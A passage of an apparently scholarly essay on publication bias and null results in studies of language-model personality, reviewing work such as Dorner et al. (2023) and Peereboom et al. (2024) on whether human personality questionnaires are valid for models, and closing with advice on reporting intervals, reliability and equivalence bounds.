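A null result can't inform anyone if it isn't published. The best evidence about unpublished null results comes from psychology, where some journals offer registered reports. Reviewers assess a study's plan, and the journal decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered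 reports.

If 44% of all studies succeeded and journals published every success, they would have to publish only about 2 of every 56 null results for successes to make up 96% of published studies. This probably overstates how many studies go unpublished, because some researchers may turn a null into a success by trying several analyses, and others may choose a registered report because they doubt the hypothesis. Two other comparisons, listed in *Preregistration in practice*, found smaller gaps in the same direction. Positive results made up 64% of preregistered studies against 79% of others in one, and 48% against 66% in the other.

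Leaving null results unpublished is especially misleading when studies test few models. Suppose 100 teams each test ten models on a trait that is unrelated to behaviour. About five teams will find a correlation that is significant at the 5% level by chance, and with ten models, a significant correlation must be at least 0.63 in size. If only those five teams publish, readers will see five strong correlations and won't know about the other 95 studies.

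Nobody seems to have measured how many null results on the personality of language models remain unpublished. Audits of related research suggest that published papers often lack the information needed to recognise a null. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two coded the same paper. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, a 2018 survey had already found that language researchers often ignored or misapplied significance tests, and a 2020 study found many standard test sets too small to detect the effects that papers reported.

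Singh audited 16 eligible claims of equivalence, which concerned compressed models rather than personality. None had a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none of the sources released the answers to individual questions needed to repeat the comparison. Five claims came with too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 rested on enough test questions to support a limit of two percentage points, so most of those evaluations were large enough but lacked the right analysis.

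That last finding may be slightly too favourable. Singh's formula is meant to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. But it allows for error in only one direction, and an estimate can miss in either, so the real chance is about 60%. For the two compressed versions described above, the formula calls for 2,730 questions, but an 80% chance would take about 3,780. Some of the ten evaluations might fall short of the stricter requirement.

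### One null result and its reception

The best-known null result on the personality of language models comes from *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (Dorner, Sühr and colleagues, 2023), which reported that models answered personality tests in ways that people do not. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A longer version, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gives the details.

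One experiment compared the models with about a million people on the 50-item Big Five test. After reversing the scores on reverse-keyed items, the researchers subtracted each respondent's average on those items from their average on the ordinary ones. People averaged close to zero, while someone who strongly agreed with everything would score 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, significantly higher than people. GPT-4's score of 0.6 was not significantly higher, but its bias toward agreeing was larger than that of 89% of people, so the lack of significance does not mean that GPT-4 answered like a typical person.

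The other experiment tested whether the Big Five structure appears in models. In two of its three settings, each model answered a 60-item questionnaire while playing each of 100 invented people, such as a vegan who does yoga every day and works in marketing. In human data, the items form five groups that match the five traits, but they did not in any of the models. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, the fit index was 0.90 for people and at most 0.55 for GPT-4, where the usual standard is 0.95. Yet Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.70 for every model, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a good scale.

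This null result is informative but has limits. The full five-factor model did not fit people well either, with an index of 0.71 on a similar questionnaire. A hundred completed questionnaires are also few for analysing 60 items. The researchers could have checked how much this mattered by drawing many random groups of 100 people and counting how often the five traits failed to appear. They also had to create the variation themselves, because the answers to most items did not otherwise vary. In the third setting, they fixed the model's answer to the first item, instead of using invented people, and let it answer the other 59 from there. The five traits did not appear there either. But differences that come from an assigned character or an imposed first answer give little information about how models differ from one another.

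Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, obtained a similar result without invented people or imposed answers. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models, varying the temperature. One questionnaire measures six broad traits and the other measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. On the broad traits, the expected structure fitted people's answers only moderately. The analysis of GPT-3.5's answers produced impossible correlations above 1, and the analysis of GPT-4's answers did not reach a solution. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically in every run, so the researchers had to exclude it. They concluded that the traits may not exist in language models.

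The evidence gives little support to that possibility. If one person filled in a questionnaire 400 times, the small differences between attempts would come from slips and changes of mood. Those differences might not form six neat groups, but nobody would infer that the person had no personality. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model resembles a population or an individual, and that nobody can validate a test on one individual. They chose to treat each model as a population, and their result depends on that choice.

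The panels of 56 and 244 models described earlier are stronger evidence because they compare different models. Even after excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item, Meyer and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.74 between ordinary and reverse-keyed items, which should correlate negatively. The expected human pattern has now failed to appear whether the variation came from invented people, randomness or differences between models. The 2023 result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of its design, although all these studies used rating scales and could share that format's faults.

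Not every study agreed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) mentions research from 2023 that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* also treats that result as evidence of a valid "synthetic personality". In the longer version of the 2023 study, the researchers suggested that the other test worked better because it had 300 items, or because Google's PaLM models were better at playing people. Giving both questionnaires to both sets of models could have settled which explanation was right.

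By 2025, the failures were being used to argue for formal guidelines. Lin's workflow, which circulated that year, cites both the 2023 study and Peereboom and colleagues. The evidence it requires depends on what researchers want to claim. Those who use a model to sort texts must show that it sorts them accurately, and those who attribute a trait to a model must also show that the test items have a sensible structure and that the scores relate to other measures as expected. Lin also requires researchers to report any failed versions of their test and to rename or refine a trait whose test fails validation.

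Describing the 2023 study, Lin writes that models agree with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", but does not mention that the researchers tested three models or that GPT-4's bias was within the human range. The 2023 study alone could not support Lin's general claim, though Meyer's larger panel has since made it easier to defend.

Meanwhile, other researchers kept publishing personality profiles. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) used reworded questionnaires, in case models had seen the originals in training, and presented a distinct profile for each model. *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling models' personality, calls standard questionnaires an important tool but recommends using several in different formats. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues gave 22 models 11 questionnaires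 in Russian and found high neuroticism in almost all of the models.

Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such questionnaires are valid for models, and warn against taking the profiles as traits in the human sense. Their main evidence of coherence is that scores on the personality questionnaires changed little between runs. That does not answer the 2023 criticism, because a response bias can be just as stable. One of their questionnaires was the same Big Five test that failed in 2023, and they could check their own data by correlating the models' raw answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items. Even 22 models would be enough to distinguish a correlation near +0.7, which Meyer found in models, from one near −0.8, which is typical of people. In these papers, researchers seem to have responded to the null result more by adding caveats than by changing their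 methods.

### The costs of publishing and of silence

A published null result can mislead readers who take a weak test as proof of no difference. Suppose an old version of a chatbot gives harmful help in 3 of 300 test conversations and a new version does so in 6 of 300. The difference is not significant, but a developer who announced that safety had not changed would be overstating the result. The rate doubled in the sample, and the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.6. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept a rise of at most one point, the test would be too small to show whether the new version met that limit.

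For personality, the main risk is concluding that models lack a trait because a questionnaire for it does not work. Readers who conclude this may stop looking for dispositions that a better test would find. The longer version of the 2023 study also warns that flawed tests can miss important problems in a model and raise false alarms about others, such as psychopathic tendencies.

If null results go unpublished, other teams will repeat the same failed test, and literature reviews will overestimate how well questionnaires work. Readers also lose the chance to combine small studies. Suppose five teams each test ten models and find a correlation of zero. Each result has a confidence interval of ±0.63, which is too wide to be of much use. If the teams tested 50 different models between them and published the scores, a reader could analyse them together and narrow the interval to about ±0.28. If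 they all tested the same ten popular models, combining the studies would reduce the noise in each model's score, but the sample would still be only ten models.

On balance, publishing even a weak null result seems better than withholding it, provided the author gives the interval and words the conclusion carefully. Those steps can prevent most misreadings, whereas readers can't correct for studies they have never heard of. A bare statement that a trait "showed no significant effect" in ten models may be worse than publishing nothing, because people will remember it as a finding.

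### What to report

Suppose a researcher finds that self-described caution is unrelated to refusals across 45 models from different families. The correlation is 0.05, and its 90% interval, from −0.20 to 0.29, falls within the limits of ±0.3 that the researcher set in advance. The researcher should report all of these figures and explain why a correlation within those limits would be too weak to be useful. If the researcher chose the limits afterwards, they should disclose this and present the limits as an exclusion bound.

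A report of a null result should also give the reliability of both measures. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the true correlation between caution and refusal could be as high as about 0.37, which is outside the limits. The result would then show that the questionnaire scores predict the refusal scores poorly, but not that caution and refusal are almost unrelated.

Readers need to know what counted as one respondent, how many models were closely related, how many runs and prompts each model received, and how many comparisons were made. Fedorinina and colleagues measured 56 traits and compared 15 users with the chatbots they regularly used. With one test per trait, about three correlations would be significant by chance, so readers need the number of null results to judge the significant ones. The report should also include unanswered items and analyses that failed to run, since Peereboom's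 exclusion of GPT-4 Turbo showed how little the model's answers varied.

A researcher who reports a null result should show that the test could have detected an effect. One way is to include a deliberately altered copy of a model, as in the earlier callousness example, and check that both its self-description and its refusals change. The report should also include the spread of scores and the correlations between items, which help explain why a signal is missing. An empty scale, such as the astrology questionnaire described earlier, can show whether an apparent pattern would have appeared anyway.

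Singh recommends releasing the answer to every item, which usually takes only a few megabytes. Readers who prefer a different limit or suspect a response bias can then repeat the analysis. The conclusion should name the questionnaire, the models and the size of effect that the data exclude. For example, a study could report that "in these 45 models, scores on this questionnaire did not correlate with refusals more strongly than 0.3", which later studies can use, but it could not show from this that language models have no trait of caution.
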